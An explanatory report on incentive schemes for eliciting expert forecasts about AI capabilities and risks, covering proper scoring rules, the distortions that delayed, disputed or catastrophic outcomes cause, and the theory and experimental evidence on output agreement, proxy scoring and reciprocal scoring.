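# Paying experts for forecasts of AI capabilities before the outcomes are known

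## Why experts cannot simply be paid for accuracy on distant AI questions

Peer-based payment schemes pay a forecaster according to what other forecasters answer instead of what later happens. Economists and computer scientists devised them for questions whose answers nobody can check in time, or at all. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 of them. AI forecasts are an obvious candidate because governments, companies and research funders want them years before the outcomes are known. They want to know when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, how likely serious accidents are and which policies would help.

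### Paying for accuracy

Paying for accuracy is fairly easy when the outcome will arrive soon. The forecaster states a probability, and once the outcome is known, a formula converts the two into a payment. The formula needs some care, because some formulas reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a sponsor offers a prize that shrinks in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% then does best by reporting 0%, because the event will probably not happen, and in that case a lower forecast earns a larger prize.

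A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she believes. The best-known one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is a penalty of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier as the first to look for a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly.

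Take a prize of 500 dollars, less 500 dollars times the penalty. The forecaster who believes 30% and reports 30% faces a penalty of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Weighted by her own beliefs these average 0.21, so she expects 395 dollars. If she reports 50%, the penalty is 0.25 either way and she expects 375 dollars. The misreport costs her 20 dollars. In general, someone who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects a penalty of

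$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

Nothing she reports can change the first term, which reflects her uncertainty about the event. The second term is zero only when she reports what she believes.

The sponsor wants forecasts to be careful as well as honest, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that scoring rules serve to encourage both. The same calculation shows the reward for care. Suppose a day of research would leave our forecaster believing either 10% or 50%, with equal chances. Her expected penalty would then be either 0.09 or 0.25, which averages 0.17, compared with 0.21 without the research. The day's work is therefore worth another 20 dollars to her.

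The argument assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average amount of money, not the risk, as Lehmann points out. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. A forecaster who believes 1% and reports 0.1% gives up four cents of her 500 dollars. For that reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer a logarithmic score for questions about human extinction and similar disasters. Under that score, a forecaster who declares an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

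### Delay, and questions that never settle

If the outcome is ten years away, a 500-dollar prize is worth about 232 dollars today at a discount rate of 8% a year. If there is also an even chance that the question is never settled, the prize is worth about 116 dollars. An honest report is still the best one, because multiplying every possible payment by the same constant does not change which report earns most. Schemes that pay only when a forecast happens to be checked rely on this. But the reward for careful work shrinks by the same factor. The day of research that was worth 20 dollars is now worth less than five, and few experts will give up a day for that.

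The constant has to be the same for both outcomes, though, and on AI questions it often is not. "Will this happen by the end of 2036?" can settle as a yes in 2028 but can settle as a no only in 2036. If the sponsor pays on settlement, money after a yes arrives eight years sooner and is worth about 1.85 times as much. Write $w$ for the worth of a dollar after a yes relative to a dollar after a no. Under the Brier score the most profitable report is then

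$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q},$$

and the forecaster who believes 30% should say 44%. A sponsor can cure this particular problem by paying everyone on one fixed date.

Delay also deprives forecasters of feedback. In Tetlock's early tournaments on political forecasting, as Karger and colleagues recount, accuracy fell fastest among experts who reasoned from one big theory and made five-year forecasts in their own field. Tetlock thought late feedback made them feel less accountable for their errors. Sponsors also cannot find out who is good at ten-year forecasts without waiting ten years, and a record on short questions is an uncertain substitute. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suspects that habits that work well over a few months, such as expecting things to change more slowly than one first thinks, may reduce accuracy over a decade.

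### Disputed outcomes

A question can also have two valid answers when its due date arrives. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based environments without instructions. Each score used a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Both scores are valid, because the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies' models and the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it.

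Under the 500-dollar Brier prize, a forecaster who had put 30% on some model passing 90% that year collects 455 dollars if the judge goes by the Standard harness and 255 dollars if the judge goes by the adapter. If the question's author did not foresee this choice, the forecaster's pay varies by 200 dollars for a reason that has little to do with her insight into AI. A careful forecaster will anticipate this and report her probability that the judge will say yes, so the scoring rule still elicits an honest forecast, but it is a forecast of the judge's ruling.

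The judge may well be wrong, too. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spread widely, including through TNW's own launch coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

Broader concepts are harder to define. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" into a checkable question. Even the price of computing power depends on definitions, because one analyst may count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and another as two. Tighter definitions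 help, but they take a lot of effort to write, and the tightest ones may leave out what the sponsor wanted to know.

### Outcomes after which money is worthless

Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks whether the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. If the firm goes bankrupt, nobody gets paid. The respondent therefore cares about her accuracy only if the firm survives, so her best report is a zero chance of bankruptcy, whatever she believes. A question about a global catastrophe has the same structure. In the formula above, $w$ is zero, so the best report is also zero. Raising the prize doesn't change the best report, because only the ratio between the two cases matters.

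The same distortion affects forecasts of very good outcomes. Sempere observes that a forecaster paid to answer "will we get unimaginable wealth?" should lean towards no, because her reward is worth less to her if the answer is yes. If a dollar would in that case be worth a tenth of what it is worth otherwise, a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% should report about 4%. A panel paid after the event therefore has reason to understate the chances of both the worst and the best outcomes AI might bring, which are often the ones the sponsor most wants to hear about.

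### Policies nobody adopts

Many of the most useful questions concern what a policy would do. Experts can be asked for two conditional forecasts, one if the government adopts the policy and one if it does not, and scored on the one whose condition is met. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, warn against treating the difference between the two forecasts as the policy's effect. Their example is a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may be convinced that mandates save lives but still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because they think governments impose mandates when deaths are already high.

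An invented AI case shows how large the distortion can be. A forecaster sees a 30% chance that the next few years will be alarming and a 70% chance that they will be calm. In alarming years, Congress would have an 80% chance of passing a licensing law for AI developers, and the risk of a major AI-enabled attack would be 40% without the law and 30% with it. In calm years, the law would have a 10% chance of passing, and the risk would be 5% without it and 4% with it. She believes the law reduces the risk in either case. Yet her honest conditional forecasts put the risk of an attack at 24% if the law passes and 8% if it does not, and a careless reader would conclude that licensing triples the danger.

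Karger and colleagues would ask instead what would happen if the government put the policy in place immediately, with all else equal. That is the right question for a policymaker, but if the government doesn't adopt the policy, no event will ever settle it. Forecasts can also change policy. Sempere notes that a high estimate of some risk may prompt measures that reduce it, and a forecast of the risk without those measures can then never be checked.

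### Where AI questions fall among unverifiable ones

A sponsor sometimes cannot check an answer when it arrives. Lehmann divides these situations into four classes, according to who can observe the truth and when. The AI questions in the table are this report's own examples.

| Who can observe the truth | Lehmann's examples | An AI question of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Never the sponsor, in any useful time | Side effects a patient reports; effects of a policy; long-term forecasts | Would a licensing law have prevented a given accident? What work will AI systems do in 2060? |
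| The sponsor, later | Demand for a product next quarter | Will a model pass 90% on a named benchmark, under a named harness, by next June? |
| Only the respondent, in the past | A witness's account of a crime | What did a system do in a test of which no record survives? |
| The sponsor, but only once rewards mean nothing | Bankruptcy; global catastrophe | Will AI permanently disempower humanity? |

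Lehmann advises using a proper scoring rule for questions that will settle soon, because each forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. Whether a question counts as short-term depends as much on the sponsor's patience as on the subject. "Will a system do this by 2028?" is a short-term question, but for most sponsors the same question about 2050 belongs in the top row. Disputed outcomes fit the scheme badly because it assumes a single truth that somebody can observe. The benchmark question belongs in the second row only because it specifies the harness.

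### Flat payment

A sponsor who wants an answer now can pay a fixed fee that does not depend on the answer. This is the usual way to buy professional advice, and any cleverer scheme has to improve on it. Sempere writes, however, that forecasting platforms generally do not pay forecasters, and that the well-funded platforms that do pay offer little, so forecasting remains a hobby.

Paying experts a fixed fee works better than one might expect. Respondents with nothing to gain from lying will often tell the truth, and experts are also motivated by reputation and curiosity. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a repeated game that paid them for matching each other's reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that earned more, while a comparison group on a fixed fee reported more truthfully. The experiment's conditions favored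 the fixed fee, since players already had the information they were asked to report and had many rounds in which to learn to cheat. Still, the result is a warning that a badly chosen incentive can make reports less truthful than a fixed fee would.

An expert paid a flat fee has no financial reason to research her answers, because she earns the same whether or not she does. An experiment by Karger and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. In June 2021 they asked online workers to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices for the end of that month. One group competed for 100-dollar prizes based on the Brier score. Another entered a lottery for the same prizes with no mention of accuracy, which gave them the same incentives as a flat fee. The lottery group was less accurate, and its median member spent 37 minutes on the survey, compared with about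 41 in the Brier group. The effect on accuracy was clear, but these were lay people answering ten questions about the coming weeks. A specialist asked about AI in 2040 has far more she could usefully read, and the experiment doesn't show whether a flat fee would reduce her effort more or whether her professional pride would make up for it.

Flat payment also does nothing to offset an expert's incentive to skew her answer when she cares what the sponsor will do with it. Lehmann leaves such cases aside because they call for different mechanisms. They must be common in AI, where many of the most knowledgeable people work for the companies under discussion or campaign for particular policies.

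### Signals, priors and shared error

Peer-based schemes try to use the other experts' answers to provide the missing reward for effort. Whether this works depends on what each expert knows and what she thinks the others know. Suppose a sponsor asks a panel whether, by the end of 2030, an AI system will complete without help a research project that takes a skilled person a month.

One panel member, Maya, works at an AI company and has watched a system finish a project of nearly that size in an internal trial. A forecaster's signal is the evidence she holds. Maya's signal is private because nobody else on the panel has it. Published charts showing how long a task AI systems can complete are a public signal, which everyone shares.

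The panel has a common prior if all its members would hold the same belief without their private evidence. Say that belief is 40%, and a trial has a 60% chance of succeeding if the answer is yes and a 30% chance if it is no. Seeing a successful trial then raises Maya's belief to 57%, and it would do the same for any other member. Under a common prior, every honest disagreement comes from private evidence. Many schemes depend on this, but a common prior is a strong assumption. Lehmann points to public datasets in which respondents start from very different priors. On AI, Sempere notes that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its survey of existential risk, though both groups are made up of good short-run forecasters. Different evidence could explain this gap, but different priors seem at least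 as likely.

A scheme has a truthful equilibrium if no forecaster gains by misreporting when the others report honestly. Suppose the sponsor pays Maya for closeness to the report of a colleague who has no private evidence. His honest answer is 40%, so she earns most by also saying 40% and withholding what she learned from the trial. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium. The scheme does have an equilibrium in which everyone answers 50% without thinking about the question, since nobody gains by being the only person to give a different answer.

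Shared error is a mistake that most forecasters make in the same direction. Suppose the sponsor asks for a year instead of a probability, and the whole panel extends the published charts, assuming that progress on tidy test tasks will carry over to untidy research. They answer 2029, 2030 and 2031, and the first such project comes in 2037. Because their answers agree closely, comparing them would not reveal the mistake. A colleague who had doubted the charts and answered 2037 would be furthest from the rest and would earn the least under a scheme that pays for closeness to the other answers.

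## Paying forecasters for closeness to other forecasters

A sponsor who cannot wait for the outcome can pay a forecaster for how close their answer is to other people's answers. Output agreement compares it with one other person's answer, proxy scoring with a combined forecast from many people, and reciprocal scoring with the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The case for honest reporting gets stronger from one scheme to the next, because a skilled group's forecast is a better stand-in for the truth than a stranger's. The case also depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and AI experts share a lot.

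### Output agreement

Under output agreement, a sponsor puts the same question to two people who cannot talk to each other. The closer their answers are, the more both earn. The scheme comes from the ESP game, which the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two strangers see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score points when both type the same word. Players labeled more than a hundred million images this way. Lehmann explains that the game makes collusion harder by pairing players at random for each picture and banning some words.

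The labels are often less specific than the players could make them. Someone who recognizes a woodcock will type "bird" if she doubts that her partner knows the species. Waggoner and Chen (2014) show in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that schemes of this kind elicit common knowledge, meaning what both people know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. There is always an equilibrium in which both give the answer that common knowledge supports, but reporting everything they know is often not an equilibrium.

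One of their examples shows how much can get lost. Put into AI terms, a sponsor asks two experts whether an unreleased system can finish a month-long research project, yes or no, and pays them if their answers agree. There is a 40% chance that the answer is no, a 35% chance that it is yes and only the first expert can tell, and a 25% chance that it is yes and both can tell. The first expert always knows the answer, but when it is yes, she does not know whether the second expert knows too. When he cannot tell, he puts the chance of no at 53%.

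Suppose he answers honestly. When the answer is yes, she thinks there is a 58% chance that he will say no, so she earns more by saying no herself. She therefore always says no, and his best reply is to always say no too. The true answer is yes 60% of the time, and a quarter of the time both experts are certain of it, but neither ever says yes. This problem is less severe for numerical estimates. Waggoner and Chen show that if the sponsor asks for an average and pays by squared distance, the experts' second-guessing of each other ends at the estimate that common knowledge supports.

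They also prove that no scheme without access to the truth can guarantee eliciting anything better than common knowledge unless it assumes something about who knows what. If only one expert holds a piece of evidence, nobody else's answer varies with it, so comparing her answer with theirs cannot give her a strict incentive to reveal it. Almost every such scheme also has equilibria in which no expert's answer reflects her evidence. Any advantage that proxy scoring and reciprocal scoring have over output agreement must therefore come from their assumptions about the other forecasters.

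### Proxy scoring

Proxy scoring asks each forecaster for a probability. The sponsor combines many people's forecasts into one number, the proxy, and applies a proper scoring rule as if the proxy were the outcome. In the version that Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, examine most closely, a forecaster who reports $f$ when the proxy is $g$ receives

$$1-(f-g)^2.$$

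With a 500-dollar prize, someone who says 30% when the proxy is 40% collects 495 dollars, and she collects it right away.

The forecaster does not know the proxy when she answers, so her best report is the value she expects it to have on average, which is honest only if it equals her own belief. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the rule is proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased. An unbiased proxy can be far off on a particular question, as long as it is not predictably too high or too low.

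An average of honest forecasts usually fails this condition. Witkowski and colleagues describe a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal chances. Each forecaster flips it once in private and then gives a probability that the next, public flip will be heads. A forecaster who saw heads believes the probability is 68%. She thinks there is a 68% chance that another forecaster also saw heads and will say 68%, and a 32% chance that he saw tails and will say 32%. The average forecast she expects from him is 56%, so if the sponsor pays her for closeness to his forecast, she should say 56% instead of the 68% she believes.

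Averaging a thousand honest forecasts doesn't help, because she expects 56% from each of them. Every forecaster has seen only one flip, so every honest forecast stays fairly close to the 50% they all started from. Combining the evidence would give a different number from combining the forecasts. If two people both saw heads, each would forecast 68% and their average would be 68%, but anyone who knew of both flips would forecast 76%. If the sponsor could recover the evidence of a large crowd, the proxy would be close to 80% or 20%. The forecaster who saw heads would then expect a proxy of 68% on average, so she would expect to earn the most by reporting her honest forecast.

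Witkowski and colleagues try to recover some of that evidence by pushing the average away from 50%. If $\bar f$ is the average forecast, their proxy is

$$\frac{\bar f^{\,\alpha}}{\bar f^{\,\alpha}+(1-\bar f)^{\alpha}},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ pushes harder. In the case of the two heads, an $\alpha$ of about 1.56 turns 68% into the correct 76%. If both people had watched the same flip, though, 68% would be correct and the sponsor should leave it alone. Choosing $\alpha$ thus requires knowing how far the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Witkowski and colleagues took their value of 2 from earlier seasons of the tournament they were studying, and long-run AI questions have no earlier seasons.

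Witkowski and colleagues concede that any proxy built from forecasts will be slightly biased, but they think forecasters are unlikely to know the direction of the bias, which they would need to know to exploit it. On AI questions, forecasters seem quite likely to know the direction. If a sponsor scored members of Samotsvety against a general panel, for instance, the members would know which way their views differ from the panel's and would earn more by moving their answers toward it. Witkowski and colleagues also acknowledge that forecasters could settle on an equilibrium of untruthful reports, such as everyone saying 50%.

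In their own test, they used the scores differently, to identify good forecasters before any outcome was known. They took 98 questions from a year of the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that supplied forecasts to US intelligence agencies, and compared 210 pairs of forecasters who had many questions in common. By their estimate, proxy scores on 30 questions identified the better forecaster in about 73% of cases, compared with 82% for scores based on outcomes, which is good for a score that needs no outcomes. But they calculated the proxy scores afterwards, so the test can't show how people behave when their pay depends on the proxy. The questions were also due within ten months, and a crowd can probably forecast the next ten months better than it can forecast AI in 2040.

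### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two independent teams. Each member makes her own forecast and earns a prize that gets smaller as the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median grows. (Lehmann instead describes the scheme as comparing the two teams' medians.) The forecasters are chosen for their strong records so that each will expect careful work from the other team. The argument is that if she expects this, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the truth.

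They illustrate the danger with a question about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer and nothing otherwise. The sponsor is asking because it does not know that careful work leads to 500 million. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. The forecasters do best by agreeing on zero, since it wins the same prize for no work.

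Karger and colleagues remove the bad equilibria by adding a forecaster, Anna, who always does the modeling. Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the tournament does the modeling, but they need not know who. The prize is large enough to justify the work, and everybody expects careful forecasters to arrive at the same answer. Bob can no longer win by answering zero or 100 million, because Anna will not match him, so he does the modeling, and so does Charlie. The same argument works for a million forecasters.

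However, it depends on a prize that requires everybody to agree, so one diligent forecaster can block the prize by disagreeing. Under the scheme that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice, a single forecaster can't do this. Suppose two teams of twelve each have one diligent forecaster like Anna, who answers 500 million, and eleven members who answer 100 million after a quick search. Both teams' medians are 100 million, so the eleven earn the full prize and have no reason to work harder.

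Scoring against the other team's average would restore Anna's influence. Both averages would be 133 million, so the eleven would gain by moving up to that figure, which would raise the averages again, and so on until they reached 500 million. But people can make these moves only if they know what answer Anna's work leads to. A few wild answers can also change an average greatly, which is why Karger and colleagues use medians in their experiments. With medians, most members of each team have to be diligent, and the other team has to believe that they are.

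Careful forecasters also do not always reach the same answer. When they disagree, Bob gains less from modeling because it may not bring his forecast closer to Anna's.

Karger and colleagues suggest that organizers require visible contributions to team discussions and have outside judges grade the forecasters' written reasons. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous or using more than two teams to stop friends on opposite teams from coordinating. These precautions are sensible, but a sponsor paying a flat fee can also require contributions and grade written reasons, so any benefit from those two measures is not a reason to choose the peer-based prize.

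Their general model replaces the all-or-nothing prize with a gradual one. Write $\theta$ for the truth, $f$ for a forecaster's report and $\bar f$ for the average report. Her payoff is

$$-a(f-\theta)^2-b(f-\bar f)^2-C(e).$$

The first term represents her own wish to be right, which the sponsor does not pay for, and $a$ measures its strength. The second is the prize for forecasting close to her peers. The last is the cost of effort $e$, which gives her a private estimate of the truth with precision $e$. Precision is one divided by the variance, so doubling it halves the estimate's expected squared error.

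Her best report is a weighted average of her guess at the truth and her guess at what others will say. In this model the two guesses are the same if the others report honestly, because her private estimate is her only information and everyone else's estimates scatter around the same truth. She therefore reports her estimate honestly too. With honest reports and many forecasters, her expected penalty is $(a+b)/e$, so the prize also rewards effort. If the sponsor sets $b$ at nine times $a$, extra precision is worth ten times as much to her as it would be with $b$ at zero.

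The result about honest reporting depends on an assumption that Karger and colleagues state in a footnote. Before doing any work, the forecasters consider every possible value of $\theta$ equally likely, which means they start with no shared evidence. That assumption is wrong for a panel of AI experts, who have all seen the same benchmark charts and read the same papers.

### When forecasters share evidence

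Suppose, then, that everyone can see public evidence that points to the value $s$ with precision $p$. Each forecaster also has private evidence that points to $x$ with precision $q$. (The letters $p$ and $q$ now stand for precisions, not probabilities.) Her honest estimate weighs the two by their precision:

$$E[\theta]=\frac{ps+qx}{p+q}.$$

Write $r=b/(a+b)$ for the share of her payoff that rests on her peers. Her best report is

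$$f=(1-r)E[\theta]+rE[\bar f].$$

To find the equilibrium, suppose that everybody else puts a weight $k$ on private evidence and $1-k$ on public evidence. In a large group the errors in private evidence cancel out, so she expects their average report to be $kE[\theta]+(1-k)s$. Putting this into her best report gives

$$f=(1-r+rk)E[\theta]+r(1-k)s.$$

Her private evidence enters only through $E[\theta]$, so its weight in her report is $(1-r+rk)\,q/(p+q)$. In equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else. Setting this expression equal to $k$ and solving gives

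$$k=\frac{q(1-r)}{p+q(1-r)}.$$

An honest forecaster would give private evidence a weight of $q/(p+q)$. Peer payment has the same effect as multiplying the precision of everyone's private evidence by $1-r$.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, derive this weight for markets, where traders care about both an asset's value and what other traders will do. They build on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. They also prove that their model has only one equilibrium, in which people overreact to public information even though nobody is irrational.

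The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate that formula and don't come from either paper. Suppose the sponsor asks Maya, whose private evidence is the internal trial, for the year in which AI systems will reach some milestone. The published charts point to 2031, her private evidence alone points to 2027, and the two are equally precise.

| Share of payoff resting on peers ($r$) | Weight on private evidence | Maya's report |
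|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2029.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2029.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2030.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 2031.0 |

When nine-tenths of her payoff depends on closeness to her peers' forecasts, she moves only about four months away from the charts, although her evidence justifies moving two years. If the sponsor asks for whole years, she answers 2031, which shows no trace of her evidence. With exact answers, a sponsor who knew $k$ could work backwards to her evidence by multiplying the gap between her report and the charts by eleven, but this would also multiply any noise in the gap.

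A larger panel does not solve this. Morris and Shin point out that errors in private evidence tend to cancel when many people act on it, while the error in public evidence remains. With $p=q=1$, the expected squared error is 1 for the public evidence alone and 0.25 for the average of a large honest panel. At $r=0.9$, the panel's average has an expected squared error of 0.83, so the panel adds little to what the sponsor could have read in the charts.

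Peer payment can also discourage the research that a sponsor most wants. Morris and Shin note that people have less reason to pay for private information when it plays a smaller part in what they do. In the model above, the value to Maya of slightly better private evidence, compared with its value when she earns no peer-based prize, is

$$\frac{(1-r+rk)^2}{1-r}.$$

With no public evidence, $k$ is 1 and the ratio is 10 at $r=0.9$, which is the tenfold reward in Karger and colleagues' model. When public evidence is as precise as private evidence, the ratio is about a third, so the prize gives her less reason to look for private evidence than a flat fee would, because her own wish to be right would influence her more under the flat fee. At $r=0.9$, the prize encourages her to look for private evidence only if public evidence is less than about a third as precise.

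The scheme still rewards work that brings a forecaster closer to what other careful people will conclude, so someone who has not read the published literature has good reason to read it. Her incentive to do research is weaker when it would teach her something the others will not learn.

### A better-informed reference panel

The sponsor can improve matters by changing whom Maya has to match. Suppose her entire prize depends on closeness to a reference panel whose $n$ members each have independent private evidence of precision $q$. They pool it, combine it with the public evidence and report the result honestly. Their report puts a weight of $nq/(p+nq)$ on the pooled private evidence. Maya has not seen that evidence, so her best guess at what it shows is her own estimate of the truth, in which her private evidence has a weight of $q/(p+q)$. In her best report it therefore has a weight of

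$$\frac{nq}{p+nq}\cdot\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

With $p=q=1$ this is 0.25 for a panel of one and 0.45 for a panel of ten, which is close to the honest 0.5. Maya would report early 2029 instead of mid-2030 if she were matched with the panel of ten. The improvement is large because a well-informed panel will probably have found its own evidence pointing the same way as hers.

The panel's members do have to discuss their evidence before they answer. If they answer separately and the sponsor averages their answers, Maya's weight stays at 0.25 whether the panel has ten members or a thousand, for the same reason that averaging did not help in the coin example.

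The panel also has to be honest, but in the two-team version of reciprocal scoring, each team's pay depends on matching the other. If the panel tries to guess what people like Maya will say, her weight drops from 0.25 to 0.125, and it halves again with each further round of guessing. Morris and Shin derive this sequence, in which forecasts end up relying only on the public evidence. The same process takes Waggoner and Chen's players to common knowledge.

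Pooling still helps two teams that are scored against each other if their members also care about the truth. If each team pools ten signals and $r$ is 0.9, each gives its pooled private evidence a weight of 0.5, whereas an honest report would give it 0.91. A sponsor can do better with a panel that has nothing to gain from matching anyone, such as one paid a flat fee. Some market designs get a similar effect by letting better-informed traders trade last.

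Karger and colleagues recognize that a forecaster may hold back evidence that she thinks the other team lacks. They propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should include the article's evidence in her forecast.

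That figure is sensitive to its assumptions. With a dozen people on the other team, the size Karger and colleagues used in their own policy tournament, the chance that they all miss the article is 28%. With 50 people who each have a 1% chance of finding it, the chance is 61%. The assumption that people find it independently matters even more. Suppose the result of a company's internal trial has a 10% chance of leaking, and that everybody hears of it if it leaks and nobody does otherwise. Each person still has a 10% chance of learning it, but the chance that the whole team misses it is now 90%. The calculation therefore suits an article in a foreign language, which any diligent reader might come across, but fits a confidential test result poorly.

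One person's discovery also has to move the team's median. If each of the 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, about five will find it. If they don't share it, the median will hardly change. The remedy therefore depends on members sharing what they find and persuading their colleagues that it matters.

### Errors that everyone shares

A well-informed, honest panel can still be wrong, and the payments will not reflect it. The peer-based part of the payoff depends only on $f-\bar f$. If every forecaster moves by the same amount $c$, then

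$$(f+c)-(\bar f+c)=f-\bar f,$$

and all the payments stay the same. This holds for medians as well as for averages. With the 500-dollar prize, a forecaster who says 30% when the panel says 20% receives 495 dollars. If everyone had been 40 percentage points higher, she would have said 70%, the panel would have said 60%, and she would still have received 495 dollars. A sponsor who waited and saw the event happen would have paid her 255 dollars for the first forecast and 455 for the second.

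A forecaster who spots the error on her own has little reason to correct it. If $r$ is 0.9 and she becomes convinced that the panel's date is ten years too early, her best report is only one year later than the panel's. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters have no reason to expect bias in a panel of people with strong records, and note that superforecasters were well calibrated on many kinds of questions. Those records come from short-run questions, so they are weak evidence about a mistake that shows up only over decades. If nobody expects the panel to be biased, forecasters who report honestly will report the shared error.

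Adding more people with private evidence helps only if their evidence does not have the same flaw. Morris and Shin consider private signals of the form $x_i=\theta+\xi+\varepsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the true value, $\xi$ is an error everyone shares, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error that differs from person to person. Averaging the signals removes $\varepsilon_i$ but leaves $\xi$. Experts from several AI companies could all overestimate their systems if every company's private tests used only tidy tasks.

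Pushing the average away from 50%, as Witkowski and colleagues do, can make a shared error worse. With their $\alpha$ of 2, an average of 70% becomes a proxy of 84%. If the true probability is 40% and a shared error raised the average to 70%, the adjustment moves the sponsor's estimate further from the truth, and a forecaster who says 84% earns more than one who says 40%.

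## What experiments on reciprocal scoring found

Reciprocal scoring pays people to match skilled forecasters, on the theory that they will then try to work out the truth. Karger and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a randomized experiment on short-run questions, having used the scheme in the summer of 2020 to compare policies against COVID-19. Lehmann calls their results very promising, though he finds the evidence on peer-based payment sparse and weak overall. The experiment supports the scheme, but it tested an easier version than a panel forecasting AI in 2040 would need.

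### Ten questions that settled within a month

Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find survey participants, and registered their analysis plan in advance. On June 4 and 5, 2021, each participant forecast ten quantities for June 30, including new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil, the S&P 500 stock index and the temperature in Sydney. They gave five figures for each quantity, from one that they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one that they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The researchers dropped people who failed attention checks, rushed the survey or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284 participants.

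Each participant received 5 dollars and was randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the Brier group, the five people with the most accurate forecasts won 100 dollars each. In the reciprocal group, the same five prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who had top records from an earlier tournament. The control group entered a lottery for the prizes, which stands in for a flat fee.

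The main measure of error was the squared distance between a participant's middle figure and the outcome. The researchers rescaled the errors so they could average across quantities as different as vaccinations and degrees. On the new scale, zero is the control group's average error, one unit is the standard deviation of that group's errors, and lower scores are better. The typical member of the control group scores below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts pull the average up.

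| Group (medians) | People | Error of middle figure | Error of all five figures | Minutes on survey | Sources per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 | 1.0 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 | 1.35 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 | 2.0 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring. The p-value for the difference, meaning the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two schemes worked equally well, was 0.40. Reciprocal scoring did better than the control group, with a p-value of 0.001. The improvement was modest, about a third of the gap between the control group and the superforecasters.

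A p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the two schemes are equally good, though. The group averages, which give more weight to people who were far off, were −0.18 for Brier scoring and −0.12 for reciprocal scoring. Given the spread within each group, that gap of 0.06 has a margin of error of about ±0.13. Reciprocal scoring could be slightly better than Brier scoring, or it could have none of Brier scoring's advantage over the control group. The test that Karger and colleagues planned in advance depends less on a few wild forecasts, so reciprocal scoring probably did help, but it's uncertain how much.

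The effect was hard to see on single questions. The reciprocal scoring group clearly beat the control group on two of the ten questions, vaccinations in India and the S&P 500. A sponsor who used the median forecast would often have received nearly the same number from any of the three groups. For example, the median forecast for the price of a barrel of oil was $71 in the control group, $72 in the Brier group and $71 in the reciprocal group.

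### The forecasts of ranges

When Karger and colleagues compared all five figures with the outcome, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). Its improvement over the control group was about two-thirds as large as Brier scoring's. Lehmann describes the shortfall as insignificant, which is true of the main measure but not of this one.

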